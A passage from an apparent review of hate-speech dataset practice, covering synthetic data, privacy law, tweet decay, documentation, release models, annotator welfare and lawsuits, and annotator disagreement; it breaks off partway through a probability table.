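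Datasets can also miss targets in languages they cover well. In eight of the 12 languages and countries that *HateDay* sampled, political hate made up a much larger share of real hate speech (as much as 66% in German) than of academic datasets. Detectors performed better where the targets in academic datasets matched those in real traffic (a correlation of 0.76), but the number of labelled posts was not significantly related to performance. Twelve data points are weak evidence, but they suggest that another 10,000 English tweets about the usual targets would help little. Part of the gap may be deliberate, because some definitions, such as the one in the EU rules on incitement, don't cover political hate.

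### Writing the posts instead

A team that can't find enough real abuse can create synthetic examples. Four of the 63 datasets in Vidgen and Derczynski's review were synthetic, as were 11 of the 75 in the 2024 survey. For one project, experts in tackling hate speech wrote hateful posts. For another, children played assigned roles in a staged bullying scenario.

Synthetic posts don't put strangers' privacy at risk, and the platforms' terms of service don't apply to them. Writers can cover a group that searches miss. They can also write pairs that differ by a few words, such as "women shouldn't commentate on football" and "more women should commentate on football". A detector that has learned to treat football as a sign of abuse will misclassify the second post.

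The main drawback of having experts write abusive posts is that their examples may be tidier and more obvious than abuse from people who mean it. The experts' datasets also contained only abuse, so anyone who trains on them has to take harmless posts from somewhere else, and the classifier may learn to tell experts' prose from ordinary tweets. Vidgen and Derczynski doubted that the whole field could work this way because writing posts by hand is slow. Language models have largely removed that obstacle, but the abuse they generate reflects their training data and is likely to be weakest for the languages and groups that most need extra examples. Synthetic posts are best for filling gaps that a team has already identified, and the final test should still use real posts.

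### The rights of the people who wrote the posts

An abuse dataset contains the words of harassers, of their targets, and of many people whose posts involve no abuse. Researchers rarely ask any of them for consent. Most treat public posting as implied consent, as Vidgen and Derczynski point out. *Privacy in Public?* objects that users submit to collection just by signing up and posting, without any explicit discussion of what they are giving away, and argues that researchers owe a duty of care to the people they study. But if researchers had to ask for consent, few people would volunteer their abusive posts, and harassers could block research into harassment. Relying on implied consent is therefore hard to avoid, but it is a weak basis for publishing somebody's words in a file labelled "hate speech".

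European law demands more. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers personal data even when a person has made it public. A team needs a lawful basis for collecting posts. Consent is one such basis, but universities often rely on their public task instead. The rules are stricter for data that reveal someone's ethnicity, religion, politics, health or sexual orientation, which abuse datasets are bound to include. One exception covers facts that people have clearly made public about themselves. It applies to a man who writes that he is gay, but not to one whom somebody else calls gay as an insult. Another exception, for research, requires a basis in law and safeguards, such as keeping no more data than the work needs.

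Researchers also have to tell people that they hold their data, unless this would take disproportionate effort. Contacting 100,000 people may well do so, in which case researchers should at least publish a notice with a contact address. People can ask for their data to be erased, although researchers may refuse if erasure would seriously damage the research. Replacing usernames with codes protects people less than it seems to, because anyone can find the author of a public tweet by pasting its text into a search engine.

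Guesses about people can count as sensitive data too. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the stricter rules cover information that reveals someone's sexual orientation only indirectly. Researchers routinely make such guesses. Elmas (2023), in *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies*, estimated whether Twitter users leaned towards Democrats or Republicans from the accounts they followed. In their 2024 survey, Tonneau and colleagues inferred the countries of tens of thousands of authors but published only totals. Teams can have good reason to guess, since they can't check whether a detector treats Black users fairly without some idea of which users are Black, but they should leave the guesses out of the released files.

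### Deletion and decay

For years Twitter's rules restricted how researchers could share tweets, but let them share tweet identifiers, the numbers Twitter assigns to tweets. *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets* (2017) traces this practice to a dataset from 2011. Other researchers send the identifiers to Twitter and download the tweets that still exist, a process called rehydration. If someone has deleted a tweet or locked their account, the tweet is missing from every later download. *A Dataset of State-Censored Tweets* (2021) released only identifiers for this reason.

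Abusive posts disappear faster than harmless ones. In *The End of the Rehydration Era*, Assenmacher, Sen and colleagues tried to download the tweets in 12 abusive-language datasets again from their IDs. They recovered a median of 69% of the tweets, but only 54% of the abusive ones. From Waseem and Hovy's dataset they recovered 64% of the harmless tweets and half of the abusive ones. For a large 2018 dataset by Founta and colleagues, the figures were 61% and 39%.

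These datasets differ in age, so the medians don't give a yearly rate. Elmas comes closer, finding that 61% of 3.5 million random tweets from 2020 were still available in October 2021, so 39% had disappeared within 10 to 22 months. Only 15% of the tweets about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, were left, after Twitter had suspended 70,000 accounts that promoted it. *It's Not Just Hate* (2022), a study of harmful speech, estimates that about a quarter of its tweets had already disappeared at the time of writing.

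Decay changes a dataset's composition as well as its size. Suppose a dataset starts with 10,000 tweets, 3,500 of them abusive, and decays as much as Founta and colleagues' did. About 3,965 harmless tweets and 1,365 abusive ones remain, so the abusive share drops from 35% to 26%. Vidgen and Derczynski add that open abuse is likely to disappear before subtler abuse. Two teams that download the dataset a year apart therefore test on different posts, and one may score better because its posts are easier to classify.

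The losses also have a political slant. When Elmas re-downloaded tweets on controversial American topics, the remaining tweets leaned further left, mainly because Twitter had suspended some accounts. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) warns that people who try to study abuse using old Twitter data may end up studying how well Twitter removed it.

After Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company announced that it would charge $100 a month to download up to 10,000 tweets. At that rate, downloading the 128,907 tweets in Toraman and colleagues' dataset would take 13 months and cost $1,300. Sharing tweet identifiers instead of the tweets themselves was a decent compromise while downloads were free, but under these terms many of the researchers it was meant to help can't obtain the tweets.

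### Data statements and datasheets

Wiegand and colleagues could find the football problem only because Waseem and Hovy had documented their method carefully. Two standard forms exist for recording such details. Bender and Friedman proposed one of them, the data statement, for language datasets in 2018. The table shows how its main fields apply to abuse datasets.

| Field | What to record for an abuse dataset |
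|---|---|
| Curation rationale | Why the team chose these posts, every search term, the dates, and any limit on posts per author |
| Language variety | The variety as well as the language, such as Nigerian English or Chilean Spanish, and any mixing of languages |
| Speaker demographic | Who wrote the posts, how the team knows, and how many authors there are |
| Annotator demographic | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion and training, and whether annotators belong to the groups under attack |
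| Speech situation | The platform, whether posts were public, what they replied to, and events at the time |
| Text characteristics | Topics, length, and the share of posts in each category of abuse |
| Provenance | Any older datasets that the team reused, with their own statements |

A further field, for recording quality, applies only to speech. The datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues proposed for datasets of all kinds, includes some of the same information but also covers later stages of the dataset's life. Its first section, on motivation, covers who made the dataset, who paid for it and what it is for. In the composition section, the team states what each record contains, what is missing, and whether anyone could identify a person from it. For an abuse dataset, warnings about slurs and threats belong here. The collection section records how the team obtained the posts and whether the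 people who wrote them knew or agreed. In the next section, on preparation and labelling, the team should list steps such as removing very short posts or replacing usernames, and state whether it kept the original text.

The remaining sections cover what happens after the dataset is built. Under uses, a team can write that the labels are suitable for sorting posts for review but not for deleting them. Distribution covers who may have the data and on what terms. Maintenance names a person who will correct errors and answer an author who wants a post removed. Teams probably find this section the hardest to keep up because research grants end.

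Most datasets have fallen well short of this standard. In Vidgen and Derczynski's review, 27 of the 63 datasets came with no information about the annotators and 24 with very little. For 27 datasets, the creators hadn't published their instructions to annotators, and for another 20 they had published only a brief summary. Only four datasets, all synthetic, fully described who wrote the posts. None systematically recorded whether the annotators had suffered online abuse themselves, although such experience affects what people see as abusive.

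Full disclosure can conflict with annotators' privacy. If a team has three annotators, a table of their ages, religions and sexual orientations will identify each of them to their colleagues. Totals for the whole group are safer, and for a very small group it may be better to describe some traits only in general terms.

### Open, gated or identifiers only

The main ways of releasing a dataset fail in different places.

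| Release | What happens to deleted posts | Does everyone test on the same posts? | Who can read the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open text | They stay in copies that nobody can recall | Yes | Anyone |
| Gated text | The holder can remove them and tell users to do the same | Yes, within each version | People who register or sign an agreement |
| Identifiers only | They drop out of later downloads | No | Anyone who can pay for access |

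Of the 26 English and German Twitter datasets that Assenmacher and colleagues examined, eight were available only as identifiers. Most of the others offered the text, often after registration or on request. According to *RP-Mod & RP-Crowd*, safely publishing readers' comments from a news site requires the site's official approval and often a change to its privacy policy.

Openly released posts can also be used to train a model to write abuse. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on a public archive of posts from 4chan's politics board, then let bots post thousands of its messages on the same board. The labels in a detection dataset make such misuse easier because they separate the hateful posts from the rest. One more English dataset probably adds little danger, because people can already get freely available models to write abuse. The added danger is greater for datasets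 in languages that those models write badly, and for lists of coded terms, from which abusers can also learn which words to avoid.

Muhammad and colleagues accepted that risk. They released their tweets, individual labels and word lists openly, and stated that nobody should use models built on them to remove posts automatically and that native or near-native speakers should check the results. Openness was a reasonable choice for languages with almost no other data, and it lets local researchers work without asking permission, but the stated limits can't prevent misuse.

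Gated release gives the holder of a dataset some control, as long as someone handles the access requests. When Assenmacher and colleagues wrote to the creators of 14 datasets, 11 replied within days. In their 2024 survey, Tonneau and colleagues found that half the Indonesian datasets they identified were inaccessible. Vidgen and Derczynski would prefer a data trust, an institution that holds many datasets and approves each researcher once. As a precedent, they describe Jihadology, an archive of Islamist propaganda for researchers. After British counter-terrorism officials tried to shut it down in 2019, it moved its material to a secure area for approved users, which worked but was expensive.

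For most new abuse datasets, gated text is the best of these choices, with usernames removed and a contact address for objections. The dataset's holder should respect users' decisions to delete their own posts by removing those posts, but can keep posts from suspended accounts if the platform's terms allow it. Suspended users did not choose to remove their posts, which are often the most useful for training a detector. Since Elmas found that suspensions cause most of the losses, a dataset that drops only the posts users deleted themselves should stay largely intact.

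## Protecting the people who label abusive posts

People have to read every post in a labelled dataset. Researchers now mostly hire crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Platforms rely on commercial moderators, who review reported posts and usually work for a contractor.

### What is known about the harm

Most of the evidence concerns moderators. According to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, they often have 10 to 30 seconds to make a decision and sometimes make thousands in a shift. They see hate speech, graphic violence and sexual abuse as well as spam. Someone labelling tweets sees far less of the worst material, so a research team can't assume that its annotators will have the same rates of illness as moderators.

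The evidence on how often moderators suffer psychological harm is weak. Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024), in *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, describe a single patient, a moderator with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). *When Testing AI Tests Us* cites a survey of 188 moderators by Spence and colleagues as evidence that screening graphic material directly affects distress. The most alarming figure comes from a lawsuit against Meta, Facebook's owner. In December 2024 The Guardian reported that a Nairobi psychiatrist had diagnosed severe PTSD in more than 140 former Facebook moderators who were suing the company, about three-quarters of the claimants. But claimants have a financial interest in a diagnosis, and the figure came without a comparison group of people in other jobs.

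Voluntary surveys of moderators can be badly wrong even when everyone answers honestly. Suppose a contractor employs 1,000 moderators and 200 have serious symptoms. If 30% of those 200 answer a survey about mental health, but only 10% of the others do, 60 people with symptoms and 80 without will reply. The rate among respondents is then 43%, when the true rate is 20%. A survey of current staff can also underestimate the rate, because it misses anyone who has already quit because of illness. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed moderators on a psychological support programme for 18 months, which is better than asking once, but people who leave the job tend to drop out of studies like this too.

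Nobody can say with confidence what share of moderators become ill from the work, and even less is known about crowd workers. There is still good reason for caution, because research on police and social workers has linked exposure to other people's suffering with trauma, depression and anxiety. Even annotators of broadcast news, which is much milder than hate speech, reported nightmares about their tasks. In 2000, their employer described arranging activities to relieve the stress.

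### Pay and conditions

*Ethics Whitepaper* (2024) reports that crowd workers often earn less than $2 an hour, have no guarantee of payment and have nowhere to complain about an employer. Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for the contractor Sama, says he earned about $2.20 an hour, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Sama's late founder argued that much higher wages would distort local labour markets.

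Some researchers pay far more. Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Fair Pay*, mention a team that promised at least $15 an hour. *Beyond Fair Pay* also examines 703 papers that used crowd workers, from leading language-technology conferences between 2015 and 2020. Only 17% discussed pay, and many of those gave the cost of a task or dataset but no hourly wage. A fair comparison of pay is hardly possible with so few published figures, which come from different years and countries.

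Decent pay would cost most projects little. If three annotators each label 20,000 posts at ten seconds per post, they work about 167 hours in total. Their pay comes to about $330 at $2 an hour, or $2,500 at $15 an hour. The difference is small compared with the salary of the researcher who analyses the labels.

Moderators with an employment contract can at least sue their employer. In September 2026 a Spanish union asked a Barcelona court to cancel 2,062 layoffs at a Telus International company that had moderated content for Meta. Telus blamed the end of its contract with Meta, and the main unions had agreed to the layoff terms. According to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026), more than half of the workers had already begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin, and the union that sued calls the layoffs retaliation.

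### The Kenyan lawsuits

Motaung sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)* sets out both sides. Motaung alleges that the job adverts used titles such as "call centre agents" and did not warn of disturbing content. Doctors later diagnosed him with PTSD and severe depression, and Sama fired him soon after he tried to form a union. Sama denies the allegations and says it fired him for bullying colleagues. Meta says it was never his employer. His lawyers answer that Sama's staff worked inside Facebook's own systems and Meta's software tracked their screen time.

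A second case began in March 2023, after Sama dismissed more than 180 moderators and announced plans to close its moderation centre. About 185 people from several African countries are seeking $1.6 billion, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. Mediation failed that October because the moderators thought the offer was too low, according to DW (2023). In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected Meta's argument that Kenyan courts could not hear the two cases.

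The labour court was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed its rulings (Capital FM, *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners*, 2026). In November the Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, was still calling for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter rules for outsourcing (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, 2026). Thirty former moderators are also claiming 3.6 billion shillings over trauma and exploitation (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

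The appeal court did not decide whether the allegations are true. But its ruling means a company can't count on an outsourcing contract, or on having no office in Kenya, to keep it out of court there. Facebook had already agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle with moderators who developed PTSD on the job.

### Why ethics review often misses crowd work

University researchers normally need approval from an ethics board to study people. Shmueli and colleagues examined 703 papers and found that 14 mentioned such a board. American rules require review of most research on "human subjects", and crowd workers count as human subjects only if the researchers obtain information about them. A team that asks workers whether a tweet is hateful can argue that it is collecting information about the tweet rather than about the workers.

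Shmueli and colleagues find this less clear-cut. A judgement about hate speech can hint at the worker's politics, and Mechanical Turk automatically records for researchers how long each task took. The people who wrote the rules had medicine and behavioural science in mind and didn't foresee crowd work, so a task can escape review even when it puts workers at risk. The rules generally don't cover research inside companies.

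Some common reasons for skipping ethics review are mistaken. Neither paying workers nor leaving the results unpublished removes the need for it. Researchers can't declare their own project exempt, because the review board or another designated official decides that. Workers aren't anonymous either. A Mechanical Turk ID has also served as the worker's ID elsewhere on Amazon, so a web search for it could turn up their product reviews and sometimes their identity.

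Even a team that asks for ethics review may not get it. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) reports that New York University's review board confirmed that building crowdsourced language datasets was exempt from its oversight, even though the team was collecting worker IDs.

Shmueli and colleagues therefore ask researchers to apply the principles of the Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics from 1978, whether or not a review board is involved. Respect for persons means letting people choose freely and giving extra protection to those less able to protect themselves. Beneficence means weighing the benefits of the research against its risks. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits fairly. Besides paying fairly, a team collecting abuse labels has to assess the psychological risk beforehand, protect what the labels reveal about each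 worker, and keep worker IDs out of released files. It should assume that some workers are poor enough to accept almost any task. Shmueli and colleagues also warn that game-like features may encourage addiction. One example is Mechanical Turk's daily goals, which on a hate speech task reward people for reading more hate speech.

They do not call for full review of all crowd work, because it could put universities at a disadvantage against companies. A short review limited to projects that show workers abusive posts would avoid most of that disadvantage.

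### Safeguards from recruitment to debriefing

The first step is to get informed consent, which requires showing applicants examples, since they learn almost nothing from an advert for "text labelling". A good consent form includes a few typical posts and one of the worst, behind a warning, along with how many of the posts are likely to be hateful and which groups they attack. Nobody seems to have tested whether this reduces later distress, but people are entitled to know what they are agreeing to.

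Screening is harder to do well. Turning away applicants with a history of trauma would mean collecting health information from strangers and losing many people who have suffered abuse themselves, whose judgement the dataset needs. It is better to let applicants decide privately whether to take part after seeing example posts, and to let them decline posts about particular groups. This advice, too, is based more on common sense than on trials.

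Daily limits depend on how the team found its posts. Random samples contain so little abuse that teams enrich their datasets with it, so annotators see much more of it each day. The table covers a hypothetical annotator who reads 20,000 posts at ten seconds each, about 56 hours of work.

| | Random sample | Enriched set |
|---|---|---|
| Share of posts that are hateful | 0.7% | 30% |
| Hateful posts among 20,000 | 140 | 6,000 |
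| Hateful posts per hour | 2.5 | 108 |
| Hateful posts in a two-hour session | 5 | 216 |

A two-hour daily limit that is generous for the random sample still allows 216 hateful posts a day from the enriched set, so a limit should count hateful posts as well as hours. At 50 a day, one annotator would need 120 days to finish the enriched set, while ten could finish it in 12. Sharing the work doesn't reduce the total number of hateful posts read, but each person reads 600 instead of 6,000. There is no established safe number, so 50 is only an illustration, and a team should lower its limit if annotators report trouble.

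A team can also reduce the total amount of abusive text that people have to read. *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) recommends active learning, in which the model helps choose the posts most worth labelling, so that people label fewer. Programmers can build and test their code on harmless dummy text and load the real posts only when training begins.

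Altering the content has the best experimental support, though mainly for images. *HateBuffer* (2025) summarises two trials. In one, showing moderators grey or blurred images led to more positive emotional responses without making their decisions worse. In the other, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) let moderators uncover parts of a blurred image as needed, which reduced emotional distress further. *But Who Protects the Moderators?* (2018), an earlier plan for a trial of blurring, proposed measuring accuracy, ease of use and workers' comfort together. They should be measured together because a filter that causes wrong decisions just moves the harm to users. *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023) notes that blurring often hides details that moderators need, and that people using it have complained of eye strain. *AURA* (2024) lists other measures that researchers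 have explored, including muted sound, blocked-out faces and a game of Tetris straight after viewing.

Text is harder to soften. *HateBuffer* proposes ways of modifying hateful text before moderators see it, but an annotator who has to decide whether a slur is hostile or reclaimed needs to see the slur and the words around it. Kirk and colleagues also warn that masking words may interfere with labelling. Masking on demand, with the original one click away, is probably the best compromise. It would help most with blatant posts, which annotators can often label without uncovering anything.

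The right to stop does little for annotators who lose money by using it. An annotator on piece rates who gives up halfway through a batch loses the rest of the fee and may worry about getting future work. Paying by the hour, or paying for the whole batch once it is started, removes that pressure. Some people will take the money and leave early, but at the rates above each of them costs a few dollars. No trial has tested this safeguard either, though one is hardly necessary.

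Support should start while annotators are still working. Kirk and colleagues recommend frequent check-ins, with both anonymous and individual ways to report problems, and a debriefing at the end in which annotators and researchers speak on equal terms. Counselling may be too expensive for an ordinary laboratory, so they suggest university services or free public resources. Crowd workers abroad can't use a campus counsellor, which is a good reason to hire a small, known team for the worst material. It is still uncertain whether counselling or resilience training prevents illness in annotators. A study that tracks only people who receive support can't separate the effect of the support from the effects of time or getting used to the work.

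### HarmCheck, for researchers and readers as well

Besides annotators, abusive posts are read by programmers inspecting the data, researchers studying the model's mistakes, and reviewers and readers of the published paper. Kirk and colleagues wrote HarmCheck, a short checklist for documenting how a project protected all these people and those the posts describe. The examples in the table come from an earlier study of hateful emoji, which Kirk and colleagues use as an illustration.

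| Heading | What the team states | What the emoji study did |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of harm protocol | Who was at risk, and how the team protected them | Regular check-ins and mental health support for annotators |
| Preview | Where the content warnings are | A red warning at least a page before the first example |
| Distance | How readers can tell the examples from the authors' own words | Grey type for quotations, and placeholders for the groups attacked |
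| Disclaim (optional) | Where the harmful text came from, with corrections of false claims | A statement that the examples were synthetic |
| Respect | How the team protected the dignity and privacy of people in the data | An asterisk for the first vowel of each slur, and no real people's posts |

Kirk and colleagues cite research suggesting that warnings can reinforce harm, but they think the benefit of letting readers choose is likely to be greater.

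Researchers face a different danger when they publish. After one paper on online misogyny came out, people abused its authors, released their personal details, complained to their funders and filed freedom of information requests to waste their time. Kirk and colleagues advise authors to warn their employer before publishing, remove private contact details from the web and feel free to refuse interviews.

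HarmCheck is weakest on protecting annotators, the people most exposed to abusive posts. Only its first heading deals directly with their welfare, and none of its questions cover pay, daily limits or the right to stop. HarmCheck acknowledges that its writers, as well-resourced researchers at Western institutions, can't claim to have centred the views of underpaid annotators. A team should add the missing questions and let its annotators read the answers before publication.

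### Handing the labelling to a language model

Having a language model label the posts reduces people's exposure to abuse far more than any other safeguard. If three people each label the enriched set of 20,000 posts, they read hateful posts 18,000 times between them. If a model labels the set and one person checks a random 2,000 posts, that person reads about 600 hateful ones, a 97% reduction.

How much a model reduces exposure to hateful posts depends on which posts people check. If the model finds 90% of the hateful posts with a precision of 80%, and one person reviews everything it flags, that person reads 6,750 posts, of which 5,400 are hateful. Total exposure is still 70% lower than before, but at ten seconds a post the reviewer sees 288 hateful posts an hour, against 108 for someone reading the whole set. Checking a random sample exposes reviewers to hateful posts less often, and it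 also catches abuse that the model missed. Teams still need some careful human labelling, because they can't measure a model's errors and biases against its own answers. Ambiguous posts most need human review, and they take longer to read and think about.

Some of the exposure also moves to the companies that build the models. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes red-teamers, who provoke models into producing harmful content, record it and start again. In 2023 more than 150 moderators who worked for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union in Kenya, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Crowd workers also lose income when the task is taken away from them.

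Model labels are still worth using for most of a training set, particularly for blatant abuse, which people don't need to read repeatedly. The money saved can pay a small group properly to label the test set and do the random checks, with a daily limit on how many hateful posts each person reads and someone to talk to.

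## Choosing annotators, instructing them and handling their disagreements

Before anyone labels a post, the team has to decide whether annotators should apply its rule or give their own opinion. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive. They argue that most dataset creators have never made this choice, so their labels are neither consistent with one rule nor interpretable as a range of opinion.

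### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave each group different instructions for labelling the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
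| Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa resembles Cohen's kappa but works for more than two annotators:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The opinion group's 73.9% agreement is only slightly above the roughly 67% expected by chance, given how often the group chose each label. Corrected for chance, agreement is (0.739 − 0.674) / (1 − 0.674), or 0.20.

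Annotators who were given the short definition agreed with each other no more than those who gave their own opinion, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. A team that gives its annotators one paragraph on hate speech may believe it is applying a rule when it is collecting opinions.

Detailed guidelines don't always work this well. The laypeople in Zufall and colleagues' study often disagreed about which posts were punishable, even with the legal question broken into steps. High agreement shows that annotators read the rule the same way, but the rule may still be a bad one.

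Prescriptive labelling suits enforcement, because a platform has to treat similar posts alike and tell users what the rule is. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) reaches the same conclusion about datasets for content moderation. Disagreement then helps with quality control, since it means that an annotator misread the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. Prescriptive labelling is laborious, because guidelines can be long and annotators need training and time to look things up. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages.

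*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) suggests that annotators should also record the guideline they used for each label, which almost no project asks them to do. When a policy changes, the team could then find the labels that depended on the old wording and redo only those.

Descriptive labelling suits research on opinion. One study cited by Röttger and colleagues found that people in eight countries differed widely over how harmful sexually explicit language is, but agreed that support for mass murder is very harmful. A survey like this needs dozens or even hundreds of annotators per post to represent a population, but most datasets have three to five. It also has no right answers, so researchers can't check whether an unusual label is a real opinion or a careless mistake.

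A platform can use both kinds in turn. It could ask a large and varied group for their opinions on a few hundred borderline posts, write the rule based on the answers, and then have trained annotators apply it. Skipping the first step saves money, but the rule then reflects the opinions of the people who drafted it.

### What annotators know about the language

Even with a detailed rule, annotators still have to work out what a post means. African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, includes harmless expressions that outsiders can take for insults. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used a program that estimates from a tweet's words how likely the tweet is to be in AAE. In Davidson and colleagues' dataset, this estimate correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42, and hardly at all with "hate speech".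 In Founta and colleagues' dataset, it correlated with "abusive" at 0.35. Detectors trained on these labels flag AAE too often.

The correlation doesn't prove that the annotators were wrong, because a search for hateful terms may bring in AAE tweets that contain more swearing than usual. For better evidence, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment on 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. They collected five labels for each tweet under three conditions, with different workers in each. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the third was asked to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for the AAE tweets.

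| Information given | "Offensive to you?" | "Offensive to anyone?" |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Telling annotators a tweet's dialect made them less likely to think it could offend somebody, but had no statistically significant effect on whether they were offended themselves. Thinking about the author's race made both reactions less likely.

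The experiment shows that labels depend on context, but not which labels are correct, because the researchers didn't compare them with the judgements of AAE speakers. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Reminding annotators of the dialect may also lead them to excuse real abuse, as a similar reminder led ShieldGemma to do. Showing annotators the dialect is cheap and worth trying, but hiring annotators who speak AAE addresses the problem more directly.

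Knowledge gained from activism or personal experience also affects how annotators label posts. A 2016 study by Waseem found that crowd workers were more likely than feminist and anti-racist activists to label posts as hate speech. In another project, people from the communities discussed in gang-related tweets drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. But expertise in one kind of abuse doesn't guarantee good judgement about another group's speech. A detector trained on experts' labels still flagged tweets in language associated with Black users as sexist at nearly twice the rate of other tweets.

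### What annotators believe

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues studied why people label the same post differently in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021). They recruited 641 Americans to rate 15 posts, five of them anti-Black, five in AAE and five merely vulgar. Participants also answered questionnaires on seven attitudes, including racist beliefs, support for unrestricted offensive speech, and traditionalism. The researchers gave no definition of offensiveness or racism, so this was descriptive labelling. The table shows some of the correlations, with a dash where the study reports no significant correlation.

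| Annotators' attitude | Rating anti-Black posts as racist | Rating AAE posts as racist | Rating vulgar posts as offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | −0.47 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common. Racist beliefs therefore account for about a third of the variation in annotators' ratings of how racist the anti-Black posts were, but less than 1% for the AAE posts. The study is often cited for the claim that people with racist beliefs over-label AAE, but this part of the study supports only a very weak version of that claim.

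The result is also strong partly because the scale for racist beliefs overlaps with the posts being rated. The scale measures, among other things, whether someone denies that racial inequality exists, and one of the anti-Black posts played down racism by comparing it with the past treatment of Italians. People who agree with a statement are unlikely to call it racist. The problem still matters for anyone building a detector, because people with these beliefs also label posts.

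Annotators' attitudes explained their ratings better than their race did. Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did (3.85 versus 3.59 out of 5), and the two groups' ratings of the AAE posts didn't differ significantly.

A second experiment was closer to ordinary labelling, with 571 posts, 173 annotators and six ratings per post. Conservative annotators rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, and the difference in racism ratings was larger for posts containing a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed. On anti-Black posts, scores from Perspective correlated slightly better with the ratings of annotators who held stronger racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of other annotators (0.17), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

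Sap and colleagues recommend that dataset creators measure and report annotators' attitudes. Some teams have gone further and picked crowd workers for their liberal views. This probably catches more racism, but it gives critics good grounds to call the detector partisan. A team that wants annotators to apply a rule can instead test applicants on posts whose correct label is clear from the guidelines, and reject those who mislabel them, whatever their politics.

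### Annotators from the targeted groups

If knowledge and experience matter, a team could recruit annotators from the groups that the abuse targets. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) tested this at Google, whose unit Jigsaw makes Perspective. They formed three pools of American annotators, one identifying as African American, one as LGBTQ and one as neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of the same 25,500 news comments. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans and a third mentioned LGBTQ people.

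The differences between the annotator pools were mostly small. Compared with the control pool, LGBTQ annotators had about 10% higher odds of calling a comment an identity attack, and African American annotators had about 6% higher odds. The largest gap was for threats, where African American annotators' odds were 40% higher. African American annotators didn't differ significantly from the control pool on overall toxicity, and they were slightly less likely to call comments insults.

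Averages like these can hide larger disagreements that cancel out. On about 12% of comments, the average toxicity ratings of the African American and control pools differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of those comments, 71% mentioned one of the groups, compared with half of the comments on which the pools agreed. The disagreements ran in both directions, and the control pool judged more of the disputed comments toxic (7.2%) than the African American pool did (4.5%). Asking members of a targeted group therefore changes which posts are removed, not just how many.

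Recruitment may have made the pools look more alike than the groups are. Applicants took a 50-question test of toxicity with fixed answers, and the company hired the highest scorers. The researchers kept ambiguous comments about the two groups out of the test, but anyone who passed still shared much of Google's idea of toxicity. All the annotators were also aged 18 to 35.

A platform on a budget doesn't need specialist annotators for every post, because their views differ most from the general pool's on posts that mention their group. The platform can use a detector for identity terms to send them those posts and leave the rest to the general pool.

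### What a majority vote hides

Most teams collect several labels per post and combine them into one, a step called aggregation, by keeping the label that most annotators chose.

A majority vote works well when annotators apply a clear rule and disagree only because of slips. If each of five annotators independently gets a post wrong 10% of the time, a majority will be wrong on only about 0.9% of posts. But when the disagreement is real, the vote discards the minority's judgments in the same way it discards slips.

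Suppose that 20% of a large pool of annotators belong to the group a post targets. All of them see the post as abusive, and nobody else does. The team draws five annotators at random, so the post gets the label "abusive" only if at least three of the five come from the targeted group. The probability of drawing exactly k members is

P(k) = C(5, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(5−k)

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of five.

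| Members of the targeted group among the five | Calculation | Probability | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 0.32768 | 32.8% | Acceptable |
| 1 | 5 × 0.2 × 0.4096 | 41.0% | Acceptable |
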